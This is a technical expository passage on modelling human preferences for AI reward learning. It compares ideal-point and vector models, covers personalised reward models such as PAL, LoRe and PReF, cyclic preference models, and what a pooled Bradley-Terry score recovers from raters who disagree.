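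For the rater who wants 200 words, the score is 4y − y², with y in hundreds of words. Responses of 100, 200 and 400 words score 3, 4 and 0. The negative squared distances used earlier were −1, 0 and −4, each four less than the new score, so the predicted choices are identical. For the rater who wants 400 words, the score is 8y − y², which differs only in the weight on y.

Cooper and Nakanishi used this expansion to find ideal points with ordinary regression. They regressed the log-odds of each choice on the difference in y and the difference in y², with coefficients b₁ and b₂. If b₂ is negative, the peak is at −b₁/(2b₂). For 4y − y², that is −4/(−2), or 2. The estimate becomes unreliable when b₂ is close to zero, because a small error can then move the peak a long way.

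### Three responses on a line

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* uses three responses at positions 0, 1 and 2 to show the limits of a linear score. A score of θy, where y is the response's position, ranks them 2-1-0 if θ is positive and 0-1-2 if it is negative. It cannot produce the other four rankings. An ideal-point score can also produce the two rankings that start with the middle response, and a score with a free weight on y² can produce the two that end with it as well.

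| Ranking, best first | A score that produces it | Scores at 0, 1 and 2 | Least flexible model that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1-2 | −y | 0, −1, −2 | Linear |
| 2-1-0 | y | 0, 1, 2 | Linear |
| 1-0-2 | 1.5y − y² | 0, 0.5, −1 | Ideal point (at 0.75) |
| 1-2-0 | 2.5y − y² | 0, 1.5, 1 | Ideal point (at 1.25) |
| 0-2-1 | −2.5y + y² | 0, −1.5, −1 | Free weight on y² |
| 2-0-1 | −1.5y + y² | 0, −0.5, 1 | Free weight on y² |

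The ideal-point model also allows the two linear rankings, with ideal points below 0.5 or above 1.5.

In the last two rows, the weight on the squared term is positive. The score −2.5y + y² equals (y − 1.25)² minus a constant, so it rises with distance from 1.25, which is now the worst position instead of the best. Cooper and Nakanishi call this an "anti-ideal" point. A rater who wants either a one-line answer or a thorough explanation, but nothing in between, might have one.

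With several attributes, the signs can also be mixed. Someone might like medium length best but think that a half-hearted joke is worse than either no joke or a good one. The score is then saddle-shaped, and the quantity in the formula can be negative, so it is no longer a distance. Cooper and Nakanishi accept this because they consider saddles useful in consumer research. A model that requires a true distance, such as PAL-A, rules out both saddles and anti-ideal points.

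With four or more responses, a free weight on y² doesn't make every ranking possible. For the four responses at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the unfolding example, a linear score allows 2 of the 24 rankings and an ideal point allows 7. A positive weight on the squared term allows the reverses of those 7, two of which are already among them, so a free weight allows 12. If a rater prefers the responses at 1 and 7 to those at 0 and 3, the score has to rise, fall and rise again, but a quadratic changes direction at most once.

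*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* adds "slack", a separate correction to each response's score, instead of a squared term. For example, scoring each response as y and adding 1.001 to the middle one gives 0, 2.001 and 2, which produces the ranking 1-2-0. Slack can produce any ranking, but a correction for one response doesn't help score another. Only the linear part can therefore score responses that the policy writes later, whereas a squared term would apply to those responses too.

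### Very distant ideal points

The vector model is a limiting case of the ideal-point model. If b₁ stays fixed and b₂ shrinks towards zero, the peak at −b₁/(2b₂) moves to infinity and the score approaches b₁y. Van Deun and colleagues trace the description of the vector model as having "ideal points at infinity" to J. Douglas Carroll in 1972. For example, a rater who always wants more detail acts like someone whose ideal is more detailed than any available response.

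But the ordinary ideal-point model fixes b₂ at −1 for every rater, so moving a rater's ideal point further away also makes the rater more consistent. Suppose a rater mildly prefers longer answers and picks a 200-word response over a 100-word one 73% of the time. If y is length in hundreds of words, the vector score y reproduces this rate. An ideal point at 1,000 words gives the score 20y − y², which is 36 for the longer response and 19 for the shorter one. With a difference of 17, a logistic curve makes the longer response almost certain to win.

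The model can represent this rater only if it has a separate scale factor for each person, which amounts to letting b₂ take any negative value. Chen and colleagues' general formula allows this because each rater can have a different link function.

Distant ideal points can also rank responses differently from vectors. Van Deun and colleagues found this when they tried to combine the two models in a program that chose the better-fitting one for each judge. They expected the program to turn all the very distant ideal points into vectors. When they ran it on rankings of ten psychology journals by 39 university staff, however, some judges remained as ideal points far from all the journals, and drawing these judges as vectors changed their rankings.

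The ideal-point model and the vector model can disagree when two responses are nearly tied along the rater's preferred direction. For example, response A might be 100 units from the ideal point along that direction and 2 units off to the side, while response B is 100.01 units away with no sideways offset. The vector model counts only progress along the preferred direction, so it ranks A first. The ideal-point model ranks B first because B's squared distance from the ideal point is about 10,002, compared with 10,004 for A. Moving the ideal point far enough away would make the models agree on this pair, but they might still disagree on closer pairs.

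Van Deun and colleagues give the example of two companies that hire on verbal and performance intelligence. One uses a vector that gives both equal weight, and the other looks for candidates close to an ideal point with very high, equal scores on both. The companies agree about most candidates, but when two have nearly the same total, the first company takes the one with the higher total and the second takes the more balanced one.

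### Responses on a sphere

If every response has the same norm, the squared term is constant and cancels. The ideal-point score is then 2a·y, and the two models make identical predictions, including the probabilities. This happens whenever a developer rescales embeddings to norm 1.

*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) describes unfolding on such a sphere. In one variant both the raters and the items lie on the sphere, and in another only the items do. Both variants allow the same rankings, except that the second also allows a rater at the centre, who is indifferent to everything. Under a logistic curve, an ideal point's distance from the centre affects how consistent the rater is, but not which item ranks first.

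When responses lie on a sphere, even a vector model's score has a peak. For example, if responses of 100, 200 and 400 words lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees on a unit circle, a rater whose vector has length 1 and points to 45 degrees gives them scores of 0.71, 1 and 0.71, and so likes the 200-word response best. Both of the rater's weights are positive, so more of either coordinate would raise the score, but between 0 and 90 degrees a response can only gain on one coordinate by losing on the other.

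The same idea turns any vector model with bounded attributes into an ideal-point model. Let φ(y) be the list of a response's attributes, and let R be at least as large as the largest norm φ(y) can have. Adding the coordinate √(R² − ‖φ(y)‖²) places every response on a sphere of radius R. If the ideal point is half the rater's weight vector, with zero for the added coordinate, the ideal-point score equals the original vector score plus a constant.

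With one extra coordinate, each model can reproduce the other. The choice between them matters when the attributes are fixed in advance, when there are only a few attributes, or when the model restricts raters' weights.

### Peaks in a neural reward model

Sun and colleagues recount that statisticians made the Bradley-Terry score a linear function of an item's features in 1973 and later used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The neural networks in today's reward models can easily produce a peak. A common building block outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. With one such block, a network can compute

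$$r(y) = y - 2\max(0,\; y-2)$$

This score rises up to 200 words and then falls, so our three responses score 1, 2 and 0. Sun and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding, a well-trained network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guaranteed rate is much slower for embeddings with more dimensions, so the theorem is little help in estimating how many comparisons a real reward model needs.

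A pooled reward can't have different peaks for different raters. Its only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it gives the same score for every rater. If one rater prefers 100 words to 400 and another prefers 400 to 100, the reward would need both r(100) > r(400) and r(400) > r(100). A bigger network or more data doesn't remove this contradiction. The peak can depend on the prompt, however. If the first rater writes "keep it short", the network can learn to score short answers highly for prompts like that one. A pooled reward can't represent disagreements that aren't reflected in the prompt.

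### LoRe, PReF and PAL-B

To represent those disagreements, a model needs some numbers that belong to the rater. In LoRe, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LoRe*, these numbers are weights on B shared reward functions. For rater i, prompt q and response y,

$$r_i(q,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(q,y), \qquad w_{ib}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{b} w_{ib}=1$$

LoRe has a logistic link. For a new rater, the developer fits only the weights, as in PAL-A. In the simplest version, each R_b is a weighted sum of the coordinates of a fixed embedding, which makes LoRe a vector model in the embedding space. If each R_b is a small neural network, R_b can have peaks.

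Because of the restrictions on LoRe's weights, if all the shared functions score one response above another, so does every possible rater. With a single shared function, the only allowed weight is 1, so LoRe reduces to a pooled model. This explains why LoRe did no better than chance in a test by Eldagla and colleagues, where it had one attribute and users had opposite tastes. Adding a second function equal to minus the first would fix this, because a rater could then put more weight on either function.

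PReF, short for Personalization via Reward Factorization, has the same form without the restrictions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward as

$$r_i(q,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\,\varphi_j(q,y), \qquad \lambda_{ij}\ \text{any real number}$$

At each step, PReF shows a new rater the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain given the rater's earlier answers.

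Suppose two shared functions are minus the squared distances of a response's length from 100 words and from 400 words. LoRe then gives raters the same peaks as PAL-A with a linear map, all between 100 and 400 words. PReF also allows weights of −1/3 and 4/3, which put the peak at 500 words. If PReF's weights add up to a negative number, the rater has a least-preferred length instead of a peak.

This freedom makes the shared functions hard to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any invertible matrix can mix the functions without changing the model's predictions, as long as its inverse adjusts the raters' weights. For example, a rater with weight 3 on humour and 1 on detail is indistinguishable from one with weight 2 on "humour plus detail" and 1 on "humour minus detail". They penalise large weights to stabilise training, which fixes the overall scale but still allows rotations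 of the functions. A developer therefore can't assume that a learned function corresponds to a single recognisable trait.

Shenfeld and colleagues present their linear combinations as a different structure from PAL's ideal points. For PAL-B, the version of PAL that measures angles instead of distances, the difference is mostly one of vocabulary. PAL-B has a network f that maps a response to a point on a unit sphere, and K prototype networks g₁ to g_K that map a prompt to points on the same sphere. Written so that higher is better, the reward is

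$$r_i(q,y) = \Big\langle f(y),\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,g_k(q)\Big\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\big\langle g_k(q),\, f(y)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. As in LoRe, the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The right-hand side is LoRe's formula with ⟨g_k(q), f(y)⟩ as the shared functions, so Bose and colleagues describe PAL-B as a special case of their model.

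Chen and colleagues' published training procedure calls the weighted sum of prototypes a "user ideal point" and the inner product a "distance". The first name is defensible because the responses are on a sphere, where ranking them by inner product is the same as ranking them by closeness to that point. But an inner product isn't a distance, and the two behave differently when prototypes disagree. If two prototypes are at opposite points on a circle, a rater who weights them equally has a weighted sum at the centre and is indifferent between all responses. In PAL-A, which uses distance, a rater halfway between a short and a long prototype prefers medium-length answers.

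The sphere also limits the probabilities PAL-B can predict. The inner product stays between −1 and 1, so two scores differ by at most 2, and a plain logistic curve never gives a choice a probability above about 88%. A developer who expects very consistent raters has to multiply the scores by a constant greater than 1.

### Cyclic preferences of a single rater

All these models assign each response a single score for each rater, so none of them can represent a rater who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. This is true even if every rater has their own weights or ideal point.

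A simple rule could produce such preferences. Suppose a rater picks the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. A is a little shorter and a little less accurate than B, and B is a little shorter and a little less accurate than C. The rater picks A over B and B over C, but picks C over A because the two small differences in accuracy add up to a clear one.

Cyclic preferences are hard to establish because careless choices can also produce cycles. A rater who is indifferent between three responses and picks at random in each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) re-examined Amos Tversky's 1969 study of such cycles and more than 20 other studies, and found no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals. Later experiments have found cycles in some people, but most people's choices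 were consistent with a ranking.

A model can allow cycles by scoring pairs of responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, call theirs the General Preference Model. In its smallest version, each response i has two numbers, pᵢ and qᵢ, and the log-odds of choosing i over j are

$$s(i,j) = p_i\,q_j - q_i\,p_j$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign of s(i, j), a property called skew-symmetry, so the two choice probabilities always add up to 1. If q is 1 for every response, the formula becomes pᵢ − pⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the pairs of numbers are points on a unit circle, s(i, j) is the sine of the angle from i to j. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

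Larger versions add up several such terms, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough terms the model can match any table of pairwise log-odds. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that builds on their model, describes skew-symmetric scores as the classical remedy for preferences that no utility function can represent. The network still processes each response only once, whereas a model that takes two responses together as input has to process every pair.

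In tests on four datasets with built-in cycles, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of choices correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward predicted between 50% and 63%. A single score can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so no reward of this kind could exceed 67% if all three were equally common. These tests show that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but not that real raters' preferences contain them.

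When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response for the policy to learn, so Zhang and colleagues train it to do well on average against an opponent policy, which can be an earlier version of itself. In the three-way cycle above, a policy that gives each response a third of the time can't lose on average to any opponent.

A model that fits a cycle may be unable to represent a response that beats everything in it. On the circle, a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart don't fit into half a circle, so no fourth response can beat all three, even if raters would always choose it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of them, some cycle has the same problem.

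Their solution is to add an ordinary score for each response to the cyclic term:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j$$

Here vᵢ is the response's list of numbers, and W is a skew-symmetric matrix. A response that beats everything gets a high r. To see how the split works, suppose the log-odds are 3 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three, with zero against itself, gives ordinary scores of 2/3 for A, −2/3 for B and 0 for C. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds leaves 5/3 for each step around the cycle.

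As published, both models fit one function to everyone's comparisons and include nothing about the rater, so they can't give two raters different ideal lengths. They also can't show whether a cycle exists in individual raters' preferences or only in the group's, because majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member has a consistent ranking. To find out whether an individual's preferences are cyclic, a developer would have to record who made each choice and ask the same person about the same pairs several times.

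## What does one Bradley-Terry score learn from raters who want different things?

A pooled model can't represent disagreement between raters, but training it on their comparisons still gives every response a score. A small example shows how those scores relate to what the raters want.

### Two camps

Half the raters want a 100-word answer and the other half want a 300-word one. We measure length in hundreds of words above the shortest response, which is 100 words long, so the two groups' ideal points are 0 and 2. A response's utility for a rater, or how much the rater values it, is minus the squared distance between its length and the rater's ideal point.

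| Response | Utility for the short camp | Utility for the long camp | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 200 words | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 300 words | −4 | 0 | −2 |

On average, the 200-word response is better than either of the others by 1. Now let each rater choose according to the logistic curve. The short camp picks 200 words over 100 with probability 27%, because the utility difference is −1. For the long camp the difference is 3, and the probability is 95%. In the pooled data, the share of choices for the 200-word response is

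$$\tfrac12(0.27) + \tfrac12(0.95) = 0.61$$

The 200-word response beats both the 100-word and the 300-word response 61% of the time, and the raters split evenly between 100 and 300 words. A Bradley-Terry model predicts 61% when two scores differ by ln(0.61/0.39), or 0.45, so scores of 0, 0.45 and 0 for the 100-, 200- and 300-word responses reproduce all three shares exactly. Checking the fit would therefore not show a developer that the learned advantage of the 200-word response is less than half the true one.

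The shortfall comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The long camp gains three times as much from the 200-word response as the short camp loses, but 95% is only about twice as far from 50% as 27% is. Stronger preferences make the problem worse, because more of the raters are on the flat parts of the curve:

| All utilities multiplied by | True gap in average utility | Share choosing 200 words over 100 | Fitted gap |
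|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 55.8% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 5 | 50.3% | 0.01 |

If the raters choose without noise, each camp always picks the response closer to its ideal, and every pair splits 50–50. Indifferent raters choosing at random would produce the same pooled data.

The pooled model has ranked the responses correctly so far only because the camps are equal in size. If the short camp makes up 60% of raters and the utilities are still five times the original ones, the average utilities are −8, −5 and −12, so the 200-word response is still best. Getting 100 words instead of 200 lowers the long camp's utility by 15 and raises the short camp's by only 5. But about 60% of choices between the 100-word and 200-word responses now favour the 100-word one, and the pooled model ranks it first.

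### The Borda count

The exact fit with equal camps depends on having just those three responses. If we add a 150-word response and keep the original utilities, raters pick it over the 100-word response 64% of the time, which implies a score difference of 0.60. They pick the 200-word response over the 150-word one 55% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.20. These differences add up to 0.80, but direct comparisons between the 200-word and 100-word responses still imply 0.45, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

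Training then finds a compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training minimises the mismatch between the model's choice probabilities and the raters', measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

The ranking that results has a simple description. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another response from the pool:

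$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[P(y \text{ over } z)\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution from which the dataset's responses come. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for each response.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score reduces the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the response's average predicted win rate then equals its average observed win rate:

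$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

where σ is the logistic curve. The right-hand side depends on y only through its score and rises with that score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo's 1929 work.

When raters choose without noise, each rater's contribution to a response's Borda count is the share of responses in the pool that the rater likes less. The count therefore depends on how highly each rater ranks a response, but not on how strongly the rater prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, while the poorer students badly need the information. Leaving it out gets the higher Borda count, although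 including it has the higher average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if raters' deviations from average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. Raters with different ideal points violate this condition. In the two-camp example, the deviations are +2 and −2 for the 100-word response but 0 for the 200-word one.

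A pooled score can also overvalue the middle option. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups of raters whose utilities for short, medium and long summaries are (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative, so the pooled model ranks them first. The first two groups lose most of their utility in the first step away from their favourite length, whereas utility based on squared distance falls least in the first step.

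### The choice of pairs

Because the Borda count is an average over the pool of responses, changing the pool can change the ranking. Suppose the two camps compare only responses of 100, 150 and 200 words. The 200-word response has a higher average utility than the 150-word one (−1 against −1.25) and wins 55% of their direct comparisons. But the 150-word response beats the 100-word one 64% of the time, while the 200-word response beats it 61% of the time. Once 100-word responses make up more than about 59% of the pool, this difference outweighs the 200-word response's head-to-head advantage, and the pooled model ranks 150 words above 200. The raters' preferences haven't changed, and collecting more comparisons from the same pool wouldn't restore the original ranking.

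Much smaller changes to the pool of responses can also reverse a ranking. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, the top two responses swap places when a third response's share of the pool goes from 2% to 4%. They also looked for reversals in Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated the utilities of groups of respondents from their answers, then calculated Borda counts for different pools of answer options. The ranking changed with the pool for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option changed for 136. For half of the questions where a reversal was possible, shifting less than 23% of the pool was enough to cause one. The respondents didn't compare the options in pairs, so these figures depend on the formula that turned their answers into utilities.

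Pools of AI responses are likely to overrepresent some answers, since a policy often generates the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Ten near-copies together then count about as much as one response. But the correction needs a measure of distance, and embedding distance may be a poor one.

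The Borda result also depends on keeping the shares of raters who chose each side. Some developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted scores then rank responses by how many pairwise majorities they win, which is called the Copeland rule. The same applies if every pair has exactly one label, because that label is then the majority. AI datasets often have one label per pair, but the theorem assumes that each response's score is a separate free parameter. A neural network is trained on many similar pairs with conflicting labels and has to average over them, so its ranking is probably closer to Borda's.

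### Anonymous choices

No other way of fitting a score can always recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove this by multiplying the utilities of any group of raters by a large number γ, then adding indifferent raters until the original ones make up only 1/γ of the total. These two changes cancel out, so every response keeps the same average utility. But nearly all comparisons now come from indifferent raters, so a dataset of any fixed size looks more and more like coin flips as γ grows.

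This works for any ranking of the responses by the original raters' average utilities. A method that beat chance for every population would therefore have to produce every possible ranking with better-than-chance probability from the same coin flips. With three responses there are six rankings, and their probabilities can't all be above one-sixth.

The pooled model can also misrank options in less extreme populations. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of raters prefer one option by a utility difference of 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by some amount M. The first option gets at least 51% of the choices however large M is, so the pooled model ranks it first even if it is far worse for the minority. Halpern and colleagues note that choice shares would reliably indicate average utility only if the link function were a straight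 line.

Some assumptions about raters rule out these constructions. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study a vector model in which every rater's weight vector has length 1, so no rater can be indifferent to everything or have their utilities scaled up. If the developer can ask raters to compare responses that differ in any direction of the attribute space, one comparison per rater is enough to find the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average utility.

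An ideal-point model in which all raters have the same scale factor is similarly restrictive. If the positions of the responses are known and there is no noise, the share of raters who pick the longer of two responses is the share whose ideal length is above the midpoint. We can therefore recover the whole distribution of ideal lengths by having randomly chosen raters compare pairs with many different midpoints, even if each rater answers only once and anonymously. In the two-camp example, the share is 50% at midpoints of 150, 200 and 250 words, so nobody's ideal is between 150 and 250. A pooled Bradley-Terry model would give all three responses the same score.

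The distribution of ideal points also gives the average-utility ranking, since

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[-(y-a)^2\big] = -(y-\bar a)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(a)$$

where ā is the average ideal point. The response closest to ā has the highest average utility.

But this conclusion depends on assuming a common scale. If the long camp cares ten times as much about length as the short camp, its noise-free choices stay the same, but the response with the highest average utility is much closer to 300 words. The model also leaves out raters who don't care about length. If all the raters were flipping coins, the model would represent their 50–50 splits as two opposed camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both.

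Developers without rater information can still look for signs that a single score is inadequate. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of one number, using a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness half, and only 53% when it was trained on both. A drop like this suggests that something missing from the data affects the choices, which could be a difference in instructions, as here, a difference in taste, or careless rating.

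### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous data by assuming symmetry, meaning that every rater whose utilities are above average by some amount has a counterpart whose utilities are below average by the same amount. If two responses have equal average utility, these deviations cancel and the raters split 50–50. If one response has a higher average utility, more than 50% of raters prefer it, because the logistic curve always rises. The majority in each pair therefore prefers the response with the higher average utility, though the size of the majority is misleading.

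The sign estimator uses only this direction. It minimises the number of comparisons in which the chosen response has the lower score, instead of minimising the usual logistic loss. The sign estimator's loss is a step function, which is hard to optimise directly, so Aouad and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. The estimator recovers the order of average utilities but not the gaps between them.

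With equal camps, the sign estimator would rank the 200-word response first even when the utilities are five times the original ones. But the majority is only 50.3%, so a developer would need about 90,000 comparisons of that one pair for the margin to reach two standard errors. When the short camp makes up 60%, the symmetry no longer holds, and the sign estimator ranks the 100-word response first, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

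Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. They prompted GPT-4o-mini with summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions and asked it how likely each person would be to prefer one AI response to another, for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a list of weights to each simulated person and tried to recover the average weights from anonymous choices. With 200,000 comparisons, the estimated average was 63 degrees from the true average using the usual method and 41 degrees using the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The improvement is encouraging because the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, but one language model produced them all, and real raters may be less symmetric.

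For ideal-point raters with a common scale, symmetry holds if the ideal points are spread evenly around their average. The sign estimator can then find which responses are closer to the average ideal point. It doesn't locate individual raters, because it doesn't use information about who made each choice. It also doesn't use the choice probabilities that an ideal-point model would use to estimate distances.

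### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to recover average utility from anonymous raters who each make a single choice. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a rate equal to the utility difference. The choices alone, without the times, follow the Bradley-Terry model.

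In the two-camp example, this model implies that the long camp chooses between 100 and 200 words in about 65% of the time the short camp takes. If the utilities are five times as large, it takes a third of the time. In that case, the choices are almost indistinguishable from coin flips, but the response times still show that the raters who picked 200 words cared more.

To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues code each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that is large for quick answers and close to zero for slow ones. The weight depends on the threshold, which they also estimate from the response times. The average of these products approaches the true average difference as the number of raters grows, even without symmetry.

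Their test on human data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and ten dollars later. They compared estimates of the average preference with a target calculated from each person's own choices. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them. The improvement is small, and choosing between two sums of money is much simpler than comparing two long answers. With long answers, differences in reading time could easily mask differences in decision time. The method also assumes that all raters have the same threshold, so a hasty rater would appear to have strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard AI preference datasets don't yet record response times.

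Response times could help an ideal-point model considerably. The utility difference between responses y and z is 2(y − z)(a − m), where a is the rater's ideal point and m is the midpoint between y and z. A quick choice suggests a large difference, and so an ideal point far from the midpoint, while a slow choice suggests one close to it. We can't tell this distance from the choice alone. Response times may also help separate how much raters care from how consistently they choose.

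### Linking answers to raters

A developer can also record which answers came from the same person. Two answers per rater are enough to distinguish the noise-free camps from raters who choose at random. Suppose each rater compares a 100-word response with a 200-word one, then a 200-word response with a 300-word one. A rater from either camp picks the shorter response both times or the longer one both times, whereas a rater who chooses at random does so only half the time. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their vector model, two comparisons per rater identify the entire distribution of raters, which one comparison per rater can't do.

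Shirali and colleagues correct the pooled loss using pairs of answers from the same person. These pairs are used to estimate how much the utility difference between two responses varies across raters, and the correction adjusts the predicted choice share for this variance. In the original two-camp example, the average difference of 1 would predict a 73% share for the 200-word response. The correction lowers that to 55%, which is closer to the actual 61%. With utilities five times as large, the corrected prediction is 67% but the true share is 50%, so the correction works best when disagreement is mild.

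If one rater of each type labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can recover the average exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Both types pick 200 words over 100 with probability 0.27 × 0.95, or 0.256, and both pick 100 with probability 0.035. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2, and dividing by the number of types gives 1, the true gap in average utility. But the method discards 71% of these labelled pairs, or more than 99% with the larger utilities.

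Shirali and colleagues tested this method on a dataset of AI responses relabelled by three simulated types of rater. One type preferred long responses, one short and one medium. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6%. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. These improvements also required more labels, because they kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed.

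Discarding disagreements is provably unavoidable for this kind of direct training when there are more than three rater types and the result has to be exactly right in the limit. The proposed alternative is to learn a separate reward for each type and then average them, which uses every comparison. Ideal-point models such as PAL-A already learn separate rewards, but they need rater identities to do so.

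Knowing raters' identities doesn't guarantee an improvement, however. Aouad and colleagues also tried using identities to sort raters into groups, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each group. Two groups did better than a single pooled model, but results got worse with three or five. The sign estimator, which doesn't use identities, did better than all of these models.

Even if we know which response every rater chose in each comparison, we may not be able to tell which response has the highest average utility. Suppose the short camp's utilities for 100, 200 and 300 words were 0, −3 and −4 instead of 0, −1 and −4, and the long camp's were again the mirror image. Without noise, every rater would make the same choices as before, but the 200-word response would now have the lowest average utility instead of the highest. An ideal-point model with squared distance assumes the short camp's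 utilities are 0, −1 and −4, and we can't tell from these choices whether that is correct.

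## Do people's preferences have a peak, or does more always win?

An ideal-point model can improve on a vector model only if raters' preferences peak within the range of responses they see. If each rater wants either as much or as little of an attribute as possible, a vector model describes their preferences with fewer assumptions. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for these peaks for decades, and people's reactions to AI responses now provide some evidence too.

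### Where peaks might come from

Many human reactions, including aesthetic appreciation and the intensity of attitudes, often rise to a single peak and then fall. Coombs and Avrunin (1977), in *Single-Peaked Functions and the Theory of Preference*, tried to derive this shape from simpler processes. Coombs's principle that good things satiate while bad things escalate explains how such a peak can arise.

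Take answer length again. If y is length in hundreds of words, a reader's score might be

$$r(y) = 8\ln y - y^2$$

where the first term is the value of the information and the second is the cost in time. The score is −1 at 100 words, 1.5 at 200 and −4.9 at 400. It peaks at 200 words, where a little more length adds exactly as much value as cost. A reader who minds the time a quarter as much has the score 8 ln y − y²/4, which peaks at 400 words. Neither reader has a basic liking for medium length. Both want more information and less reading, and they differ only in how they trade one against the other.

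As answers get longer, the slope of the information term falls and the slope of the penalty term rises. The difference between the slopes can go from positive to negative only once, so the score has at most one peak. That peak may be at a length that no available response reaches. If an attribute has no escalating penalty, the score keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

Coombs and Avrunin conclude that a single peak is inevitable if there is one component, quite likely if there are two, and "must be contrived" if there are three or more. Extra components can remove the peak. If a 100-word answer and a 300-word answer both contain a good joke and the 200-word answer doesn't, a rater who likes medium length may still rank the 200-word answer last. AI responses differ in dozens of ways, so we should expect a peak along length only among responses that are otherwise similar.

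### Personality questionnaires

Personality researchers have debated the same two shapes, using data in which people say whether a statement describes them. In a dominance model, the chance of agreeing with "I am organized" rises steadily with how organized a person is. In an ideal-point model, people agree with statements close to their own position and can disagree because they are either above or below the statement. The two models make different predictions for a statement such as "My life has had about equal amounts of ups and downs". Under the ideal-point model, very happy and very unhappy people should both reject it.

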